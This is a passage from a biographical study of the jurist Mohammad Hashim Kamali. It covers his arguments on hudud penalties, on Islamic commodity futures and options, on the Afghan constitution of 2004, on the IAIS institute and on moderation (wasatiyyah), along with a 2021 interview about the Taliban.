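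Kamali's explanation for part of this was that the Prophet insisted on punishing reported offences to stop tribes from interfering in justice, and that jurists later mistook this measure against tribal power for a ban on judicial discretion. This is plausible for the thief with powerful relatives but explains little about people who confessed voluntarily.

Kamali's second argument, which does not depend on rereading the verses, draws on the Syrian jurist Mustafa al-Zarqa, who held that a state may suspend the hudud and use other penalties until conditions suit them. Yusuf al-Qaradawi observed that the Qur'an has one verse on punishing theft and dozens on alms and helping the poor, so a state that neglects the poor should not start with amputation. Conservatives can accept this argument more easily because it keeps the classical rule and disputes only the timing. Kamali complained that Malaysian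 supporters of hudud had ignored such scholars and treated a set of punishments as the test of whether a state was Islamic. An article from the Islam and Liberty Network praised his message as "bold and clear".

Kelantan has never carried out the hudud penalties. The federal parliament controls most criminal law in Malaysia, and a federal act of 1965 limits shariah courts to three years in prison, a fine of RM5,000 and six strokes of the cane. Terengganu, another state under PAS, passed a similar law in 2002 and faced the same federal limits. Kelantan approved an amended version in 2015, and the PAS president Abdul Hadi Awang then asked parliament to raise the limits on shariah courts, but his bill lapsed without a vote when parliament dissolved in 2018. In February 2024 the Federal Court struck down sixteen provisions of a separate 2019 Kelantan criminal code because the state had legislated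 on federal matters. None of these outcomes depended on Kamali's reading of the Qur'an. He returned to both state laws in separate chapters of *Crime and Punishment in Islamic Law* (2019).

### Futures and options

A futures contract fixes a price now for goods to be delivered later. Suppose a Malaysian grower expects to harvest 25 tonnes of palm oil in three months and fears that the price will drop. He sells a futures contract for 25 tonnes at RM4,000 a tonne. If the price falls to RM3,500, he sells his oil to a local mill for RM87,500. He also buys a matching contract at the lower price, which cancels the first and leaves him a gain of RM12,500. If the price rises instead, his loss on the contract offsets the extra money he makes on the oil.

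An option instead gives him the right, but not the obligation, to sell at RM4,000. The last column assumes he buys one for RM2,500 and sells no futures.

| Price at harvest | Sale of the oil | Gain or loss on futures | Total with futures | Total with an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM3,500 | RM87,500 | +RM12,500 | RM100,000 | RM97,500 |
| RM4,500 | RM112,500 | −RM12,500 | RM100,000 | RM110,000 |

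Many jurists forbid futures contracts, even when a palm oil grower uses one only to protect himself. When he signs, the oil is still on the trees, so he is selling something he does not hold. Neither side hands over anything except a deposit of about 10 percent, so they exchange one debt for another. The contract may also involve gharar, or excessive uncertainty, which Islamic commercial law forbids. The buyer may be a speculator who never wanted palm oil, which looks like gambling, and Kamali himself reported that only about 2 percent of futures contracts end in delivery.

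He answered these objections in a 1996 article that preceded the book. The first rests on the Prophet's words to the trader Hakim ibn Hizam, "Do not sell what is not with you." Hakim used to sell goods he did not have and then buy them in the market. Kamali noted weaknesses in the hadith's chain of transmission and suggested that it expressed disapproval more than a total ban. Many jurists had also limited it to specific objects, such as a particular camel, and not interchangeable goods. Ibn Taymiyya thought the real concern was whether the seller could deliver.

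Kamali built on that last reading. Medina's market was small, and a trader who promised goods might fail to find them. A modern exchange has a clearing house, which becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer and guarantees that both will perform. He reasoned that if the effective cause of the ban is the risk of non-delivery, the ban lapses once the guarantee removes that risk. This argument depends on the guarantee being reliable. Kamali wrote that the clearing house "has always performed as promised", but Kuala Lumpur's commodity clearing house had failed in 1983 after palm oil brokers defaulted.

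A related rule forbids a buyer to resell goods before taking possession of them. The hadiths behind it mention only foodstuffs, and Malik confined it to food grains, so Kamali concluded that it does not apply to palm oil. For grain, he argued that what counts as possession depends on custom, and that a warehouse receipt can be enough.

The ban on exchanging debt for debt depends on a hadith with a single transmitter, Musa ibn Ubayda, whom hadith critics considered weak. Jurists had often appealed to consensus as well, but Kamali replied that they could not have agreed on the ban when they disagreed about which transactions it covered. This part of his case drew attention from economists, including Tag El-Din (2004) in *The Question of an Islamic Futures Market*.

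Kamali distinguished the risk in gambling from the risk in futures trading. A gambler creates a risk that did not exist before he placed his bet. The price of palm oil may fall whether or not anyone trades futures, and the speculator takes over that risk from a grower who does not want it. Kamali accepted that speculation could become excessive and wanted exchanges to cap daily trading and the size of each trader's position. He left out futures on interest rates, currencies and share indices. For commodity futures, he relied on the presumption that transactions are lawful unless a text forbids them, and on the shariah's purpose of protecting property.

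The Fiqh Academy of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference (OIC), a council of jurists from Muslim states, had ruled the other way in its May 1992 resolution *Financial Markets*. The resolution forbids the usual futures contract, which a trader can cancel with an opposite one. It also forbids a contract that must end in delivery, because both payment and goods come later. A grower and a refiner who both intend to exchange real oil would therefore break the rule too, so gambling is not the Academy's only concern.

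The Academy recommended *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays the full price in advance for later delivery. In the example, a refiner would pay the grower RM100,000 three months before the harvest. The grower gets a fixed price and immediate cash, but the refiner ties up the whole sum and, under the Academy's resolution, cannot resell the oil until he receives it. An article in Islamic Finance News accepts that this restriction would deprive a futures market of the liquidity it needs, but says there is no alternative to the rules of salam. Kamali considered salam too expensive as a hedge. In a later paper, *Fiqhi Issues in Commodity Futures*, he accused the academies in Mecca and Jeddah of taqlid for judging a new contract by the rules of an old one.

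Kamali's case for options, which he called tentative in a 1997 article, started from the right to cancel a sale in classical law. The Prophet told a man whom traders kept cheating to reserve the right to cancel a purchase within three days. Hanbali jurists let the parties agree on longer periods, and Kamali argued that a seller who grants such a right may charge for it. He found a parallel in *urbun*, a deposit that the buyer forfeits if he withdraws. The caliph Umar's officer in Mecca once bought a building for 4,000 dirhams to use as a prison, on terms that gave the seller 400 if Umar rejected the deal. Most schools disallowed urbun, but the Hanbalis accepted it.

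The Academy ruled that an option is neither money, nor a usable benefit, nor a financial right that a person may waive, and so cannot be the object of a contract. The jurist Abd al-Wahhab AbuSulayman similarly held that a bare right is not property. He also wrote that neither side hands anything over at the start, but Kamali correctly pointed out that the buyer pays the premium immediately. However, the classical right to cancel belongs to a particular sale, while traders buy and sell options separately and often let them expire. Kamali admitted that the older jurists had not imagined this, and his analogy between the two does not fully account for the difference.

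Ong and Jeong (2012), in *Commodity Futures Trading*, found Kamali's textual arguments on futures compelling but his economics too optimistic. He had cited research showing that futures steady prices, but Ong and Jeong blamed speculators for the energy and food crises of the following decade. They also argued that if public benefit can justify futures, it can justify banning them once they do harm. Ong first wrote the study as a dissertation at IIUM in 2000, while Kamali was teaching there, so its criticism is more telling than its praise. The Pakistani jurist Taqi Usmani, whom they quote, rejects futures even for hedging. The Academy confirmed its commodities ruling in 2005, and its later resolution on hedging still treats options and most futures as illicit.

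Malaysian regulators were more receptive. The Shariah Advisory Council of the Securities Commission, which decides what the country's Islamic capital market may trade, approved palm oil futures in the late 1990s. Kamali has served on that council, according to his biography at the legal publisher CLJ, but it gives no dates, so his part in the decision is unclear. The record of his other posts in finance is also patchy:

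- **CIMB:** member and chairman of the Malaysian banking group's shariah committee, with no published dates. Zonebourse, a financial data site, lists him separately as an independent director of CIMB Islamic Bank from 2009 to 2013.
- **Sun Life Malaysia Takaful:** adviser to this Islamic insurer, which took its present name in 2013. Any service under that name must be later.
- **Stanlib:** adviser to the South African asset manager, which dates from 2002.

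## Constitutional advice, IAIS Malaysia and the case for moderation, 2003 to the present

Since his London thesis, Kamali had asked how a parliament could make law without breaking with the shariah. In 2003 he got a chance to work on the question in his own country.

### The Afghan constitution of 2004

After the fall of the Taliban in 2001, a small team drafted a new constitution for Afghanistan. A Constitution Review Commission of thirty-five members consulted the public and revised the draft in 2003, and a grand assembly approved the final text in January 2004. ICLRS lists Kamali as a member of the commission and at times its chairman, but does not credit him with any particular clause. His membership alone is weak evidence of his influence on the final text, because the assembly amended the commission's draft before approving it.

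His writings from that year are firmer evidence of his contribution to the debate. ConstitutionNet lists three pieces he published in Kabul journals between July and September 2003. One covered Islam in Afghanistan's successive constitutions, and another, in Dari, examined the constitution in light of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

The final text declares Afghanistan an Islamic republic, makes Islam the state religion and, as FindLaw noted, forbids any law contrary to the beliefs and provisions of Islam. The 1964 constitution had protected only Islam's basic principles. "Provisions" translates *ahkam*, the jurists' word for individual rulings, so the newer clause can also rule out laws that conflict with more detailed rules of Islamic law.

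How far it reaches depends on whether it protects the shariah alone or fiqh as well. The Civil Code, for example, sets the marriage age for girls at sixteen, while classical Hanafi jurists let a father marry off a younger daughter. A judge who counted their rulings among Islam's provisions could reject the statute, but one who looked for a command in the Qur'an or the sunna would find none that girls must marry young, and could uphold it. Waseh had defended Amanullah's ban with much the same argument in 1924.

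A Stockholm professor of international law gave some support to the more flexible reading in *The Sharî'a in the New Afghan Constitution*. He described juristic interpretations as human products, which a jurist or legislator may change as circumstances change. Kamali likewise wanted judges to read the Islamic clauses together with the constitution's other values and to consider public welfare and changing conditions, reasoning that Islam itself accepts reform of its law.

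Niaz Shah was less hopeful. He classified the constitution's provisions on women as neutral, protective or discriminatory, and called the text a step in the right direction that still needed major revision. His main worry was that the Supreme Court could review human rights treaties for compatibility with Islamic norms and put Islamic law first where they conflicted. Afghanistan had ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women without reservations, but Shah thought this meant little if the court had that power. Kamali's approach offers women more only if the judges share it. In January 2004, days after the assembly approved the constitution, the Supreme Court protested when Kabul television showed a woman singing.

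Where no statute covers a case, Article 130 tells judges to follow Hanafi law within the limits of the constitution. This largely kept the 1964 arrangement, although Article 131 now let Shia citizens use Shia law in personal matters. The danger in Article 130 became clear in 2006, when prosecutors sought the death penalty for Abdul Rahman, a convert to Christianity, and relied on Hanafi law because the penal code did not list apostasy as a crime. Under foreign pressure, the court sent the case back for lack of evidence, and Rahman left for Italy. No court decided whether the classical death penalty for apostasy was a provision of Islam, which Kamali had denied in *Freedom of Expression in Islam*.

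In 2005, Kamali published a chapter on the treatment of the shariah and personal law in Afghanistan's 2004 constitution. He later wrote a longer study, *Afghanistan's Constitution Ten Years On* (2014), for the Afghanistan Research and Evaluation Unit in Kabul. The United States Institute of Peace (2014), which helped pay for the study, described it as the first major study of the constitution. Kamali recorded in *Seminar on Ten years of the Afghan Constitution* that Afghanistan's second vice president, Sarwar Danish, presided over the launch in Kabul that November.

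The Taliban set the constitution aside when they retook power in August 2021. *The Taliban, Afghan Constitutionalism and Modern Islamic Law States* later compared Afghanistan's experience with the constitutions of twenty-nine states and examined whether the public could take part in writing a new constitution under Taliban rule. Kamali's commission had been able to consult the public in 2003.

### Advice to the United Nations

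Kamali's other constitutional work is less well documented. His CLJ biography lists him as a UN shariah expert on the constitutions of Iraq, the Maldives and Somalia in 2004–05. His ICLRS biography describes him as a consultant on the constitutions of Iraq and the Maldives and as an adviser to the UN on a new constitution for Somalia. Neither describes the advice he gave.

All three countries later adopted a clause like Afghanistan's.

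| Country | Constitution | What a law must not contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 2004 | The beliefs and provisions of Islam |
| Iraq | 2005 | The established provisions of Islam, the principles of democracy, or the constitution's basic rights |
| Maldives | 2008 | Any tenet of Islam |
| Somalia | 2012 (provisional) | The general principles and objectives of the shariah |

The Somali clause is the closest to Kamali's own thinking, since it mentions the objectives of the shariah (maqasid). But Somalia adopted it about seven years after the dates CLJ gives for his advice, and by then many Muslim reformers were using the same language. Under Iraq's clause, a judge may have to decide what to do when an established ruling of Islam conflicts with a democratic principle, and the constitution does not rank them. Kamali's writings on legal theory had already touched on this problem.

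### IAIS Malaysia and Islam Hadhari

Kamali wrote the foreword to a 2006 book by Abdullah Badawi, Malaysia's prime minister from 2003 to 2009, about a government programme that Abdullah called *Islam Hadhari*, or civilisational Islam. Its ten principles included piety, just government, mastery of knowledge, economic development and protection for women and minorities. The programme also helped Abdullah's party, UMNO, compete with PAS by offering Muslim voters a picture of Islamic government that did not depend on the hudud.

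IAIS Malaysia grew out of this programme. According to its entry on Connect2Dialogue, a directory of dialogue organisations, it is an independent, non-profit institute that began in 2008 with government funding, and its research aims include the intellectual development of Islam Hadhari.

Sources disagree about when IAIS Malaysia started. ICLRS dates Kamali's leadership from 2007, and Free Malaysia Today's *Maszlee Malik appointed chairman of Islamic think tank* (2023) gives the same year for the institute's start, but the institute's own publications give 2008. A ConstitutionNet profile may explain the difference. It calls Kamali chairman of the "Hadhari Institute of Advanced Islamic Studies" and lists no works later than 2007. Most likely he took charge of the project under that name in 2007, and the institute opened under its present name the following year.

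Abdullah's successor, Najib Razak, dropped his slogan, but the institute survived and stayed close to government. Abdullah became its chairman in 2014, and The Star reported that Najib affirmed state support for its research in his letter on the appointment. Maszlee Malik, a former education minister, became chairman in March 2023. The next year Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim praised the institute's contribution to Malaysia's "soft diplomacy", according to The Star's *PM hopes IAIS Malaysia continues leading discourse on issues faced by Muslims* (2024).

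Given this history, it is generous to call the institute "independent", and ISIS Malaysia notes that it also makes policy recommendations to the government. Kamali's opinions did not necessarily come from ministers, since he had published his criticism of the Kelantan hudud bill in 1995, long before he ran an institute. The greater risk is in the choice of subjects, because a researcher can be sincere in everything he writes and still avoid questions that would embarrass his funders.

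By early 2018 IAIS had held about 280 events in nine years. It also publishes a journal, *Islam and Civilisational Renewal*. According to the journal's description, two outside reviewers assess each suitable article without knowing who wrote it, and articles must include practical policy recommendations. The journal's stated founding year is 2008, but its archive lists the July 2010 issue as the fourth of a quarterly first volume, so the first issue probably came out in late 2009. In 2019 the journal went from four issues a year to two.

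The journal's *Aims and Scope* lists four principles: tajdid (renewal), islah (reform), wasatiyyah (moderation) and the maqasid. Kamali had written about the maqasid at IIUM, and he took up the other three more fully during his years at the institute.

### Renewal and reform

Kamali set out his view of renewal in *Tajdid, Islah and Civilisational Renewal in Islam* (2018). The idea comes from a hadith in which the Prophet says that at the turn of each century God will send the Muslim community someone to renew its religion. Such a person is called a *mujaddid*, or renewer.

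The wording raises several questions, and Kamali generally preferred the broader answer:

- **Who renews?** The Arabic word for "someone" can also mean several people. Kamali therefore accepted renewal by groups, in which a jurist might work alongside an economist and a political scientist.
- **When?** Medieval scholars argued over whether a renewer had to appear just before or just after the turn of a century. Kamali favoured those who took the century as a rough interval, and compared it with Ibn Khaldun's theory that civilisations rise and fall over about four generations.
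- **What do they renew?** The hadith refers to the community's religion, which Kamali took to mean Islam as Muslims practise it in the renewer's own time. A renewer therefore applies Islamic principles to present conditions and does not try to recreate seventh-century Medina.

Early definitions were narrower. Al-Zuhri (died 724) described tajdid as reviving what had died out because people neglected the Qur'an and the sunna. Ibn al-Athir (died 1210), who lived when the schools of law were well established, expected a renewer to preserve them. Kamali noted that scholars of that period tended to nominate renewers from their own schools. In the twentieth century, al-Qaradawi defined tajdid as combining what is useful in the old with what is suitable in the new.

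Tajdid is broader than ijtihad. A jurist practises ijtihad mainly to answer practical legal questions, while tajdid can extend to science, economics and the general life of the community. Kamali still required a renewer to know that belief, worship, morality and the decisive commands of scripture may not change, while the rules on civil transactions are open to interpretation. A renewer must also understand necessity, the reasons behind texts, public benefit and custom.

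The punishment for theft is hard to place in this division. The Qur'an's command to cut off a thief's hand looks decisive, so a conservative could place it among the things that may not change. In *Punishment in Islamic Law*, Kamali avoids this problem by treating the next verse, on repentance, as part of the same command. But this means that a reformer has to win the argument over what a text says before he can classify it, and the list of qualifications does not help him do that.

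*Islah* means reform, and in the Qur'an it also covers reconciliation and putting right what is corrupt. Modern writers associate it mainly with Jamal al-Din al-Afghani, Muhammad Abduh and Rashid Rida, who attacked taqlid and insisted that faith and reason were compatible. The philosopher Seyyed Hossein Nasr ranked tajdid (renewal) above islah because he thought only tajdid had Islamic roots. Kamali agreed that tajdid had the stronger textual basis but saw the two as complementary, because renewal achieves little unless it leads to reform.

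He also admitted that Muslims have never agreed on a definition of islah, partly because almost every movement claims to practise it. Some accounts include even the Wahhabis among the reformers because they wanted to return to the simplicity of early Islam, although they saw no need to reinterpret texts for modern life. Al-Qaradawi's test was that a true renewer rejuvenates the religion "by the religion itself", but this does not distinguish Abduh from the Wahhabis, since both could have accepted it.

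### The middle path

Kamali offered moderation as a further guide. His book *The Middle Path of Moderation in Islam* (Oxford University Press, 2015) starts from Qur'an 2:143, which describes Muslims as a middle community (*ummatan wasatan*) meant to be witnesses over mankind. *Wasat* means middle but can also mean just or best, and a hadith in al-Bukhari's collection explains it in this verse as "just".

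The second meaning, justice, is important because the midpoint between two positions is often wrong. If wasatiyyah means justice, a judge who hears one honest witness and one liar has to find out who is telling the truth, not believe half of what each says. Kamali linked moderation closely to justice for this reason, and treated moderation as a virtue of communities and nations as well as individuals.

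The Qur'an identifies both extremes in some matters. Qur'an 25:67, for example, praises people who are neither wasteful nor miserly when they spend. A well-known hadith gives similar guidance on worship. When three men resolved to pray all night, to fast every day and never to marry, the Prophet told them that he slept, broke his fasts and married. A believer can apply these examples without much theory because most people can recognise waste, miserliness and exhaustion.

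Kamali extended the principle of wasatiyyah (moderation) to women's rights, the environment, finance and globalisation, where people disagree about what the extremes are. His position on hudud lies between abolishing the penalties and imposing them whenever the proof is complete. A PAS leader could answer that hudud with strict rules of proof are already the middle way between having no hudud and applying them freely. A jurist can use wasatiyyah as a caution against excess but not to determine what counts as excessive, so Kamali has to return to the text and its purposes to choose between these positions.

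This vagueness also makes the word useful to governments. Najib launched a Global Movement of Moderates at the United Nations in 2010, but his government later used the Sedition Act against opposition politicians, academics and a cartoonist. The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani had made a related complaint in 2004, that Western governments sorted Muslims into good and bad by their politics rather than their faith.

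Kamali's earlier work on free speech contains a partial answer. His test for sedition protects peaceful criticism, so a ruler who jails peaceful critics in the name of moderation fails that test. But a government could accept his case for moderation without accepting his argument about free speech.

### The 2021 interview

The return of the Taliban was difficult for Kamali to judge. Michele Brignone interviewed him for the Oasis International Foundation in *Twenty years after 11 September*, first published in Italian on 10 September 2021, less than a month after Kabul fell.

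Kamali welcomed the American withdrawal. He thought the United States had promised peace and good government but delivered worse security, greater inequality and a flourishing opium trade. He described al-Qaeda and the Islamic State as small minorities reacting to Western militarism, and believed that Muslims were losing patience with them and turning to wasatiyyah. He offered no figures for this. He also credited the last twenty years with gains in free expression and women's rights, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that American talk of such values had been empty.

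Kamali said that between 1996 and 2001 the Taliban had restored order, though brutally, and eradicated opium. The opium claim is too generous, because their ban cut poppy growing by around 90 percent in 2001 but covered only one harvest before they lost power. He found their new promises on women's education and work encouraging, but warned that they might not keep them. When Brignone asked whether an advocate of moderation should worry about their methods, Kamali called them "ruthless people in ruthless times" and said his worry was growing by the week.

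The caution was justified. Three days before the interview appeared, the Taliban had announced a caretaker cabinet with no women. That month they reopened secondary schools for boys only, and in December 2022 they barred women from universities.

In the interview, Kamali was willing to weigh evidence against his own hopes, and he did not let his anger at the war turn into support for the Taliban. But he set the Taliban's order and opium control against their brutality without saying how much brutality order could excuse. His legal theory could have given him a firmer standard. Protecting life and protecting intellect are both essential maqasid, so a government that kills without proper trials or keeps girls out of school fails that standard whatever it does about opium.

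Kamali was more precise about how moderation applied to relations between religions, where it meant cooperating when possible and leaving doctrine alone. The Berkley Center lists him among the original signatories of *A Common Word Between Us and You*, a 2007 open letter from 138 Muslim scholars and leaders to Christian leaders that proposed love of God and love of neighbour as common ground. In 2021 he admitted that he did not expect very much from such efforts. He doubted that dialogue could reach religious doctrine, but thought the goodwill it created could serve practical ends, and that Sunnis and Shias also needed dialogue with each other. He praised Pope Francis and the Grand Imam of al-Azhar for signing the Document on Human Fraternity, because he saw the pope as someone who acted as well as talked.

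### Honours and present position

Kamali won the Isma'il al-Faruqi Award for Academic Excellence in 1995 and 1997, and King Abdullah II of Jordan's international award for services to Islam in 2010. Sultan Nazrin Shah of Perak, a Malaysian state, gave him the title Dato' in 2020. Between 2009 and 2022, he appeared in seven editions of *The Muslim 500*, an annual list of influential Muslims.

Several of these distinctions are connected to Jordan. The Royal Islamic Strategic Studies Centre in Amman publishes *The Muslim 500*, a royal institute in the same city organised *A Common Word*, and ICLRS lists Kamali as a senior fellow of Jordan's Royal Academy. These honours therefore reflect his ties to these institutions as well as the reach of his books. He received the al-Faruqi awards earlier, when he was known mainly as a teacher and writer.

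CLJ credits him with 46 books and 260 academic articles. His known link with artificial intelligence is through citations by other authors. For example, Kannike and Fahm's *Exploring The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from An Islamic Ethical Perspective* (2025) lists two of his legal writings.

Biographies differ on whether he still runs IAIS. ICLRS lists him as chief executive from 2007 to the present, while CLJ describes him as its former chief executive and now an adjunct fellow. The CLJ biography is probably more recent, since it includes his 2022 listing in *The Muslim 500*, but it gives no date for the handover and names no successor. Maszlee's appointment in 2023 does not settle the date, because he became chairman, not chief executive. In November 2025, a notice from the Islamic Renaissance Front, a Malaysian reform group, named Ahmad Badri Abdullah as the institute's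 deputy chief executive.
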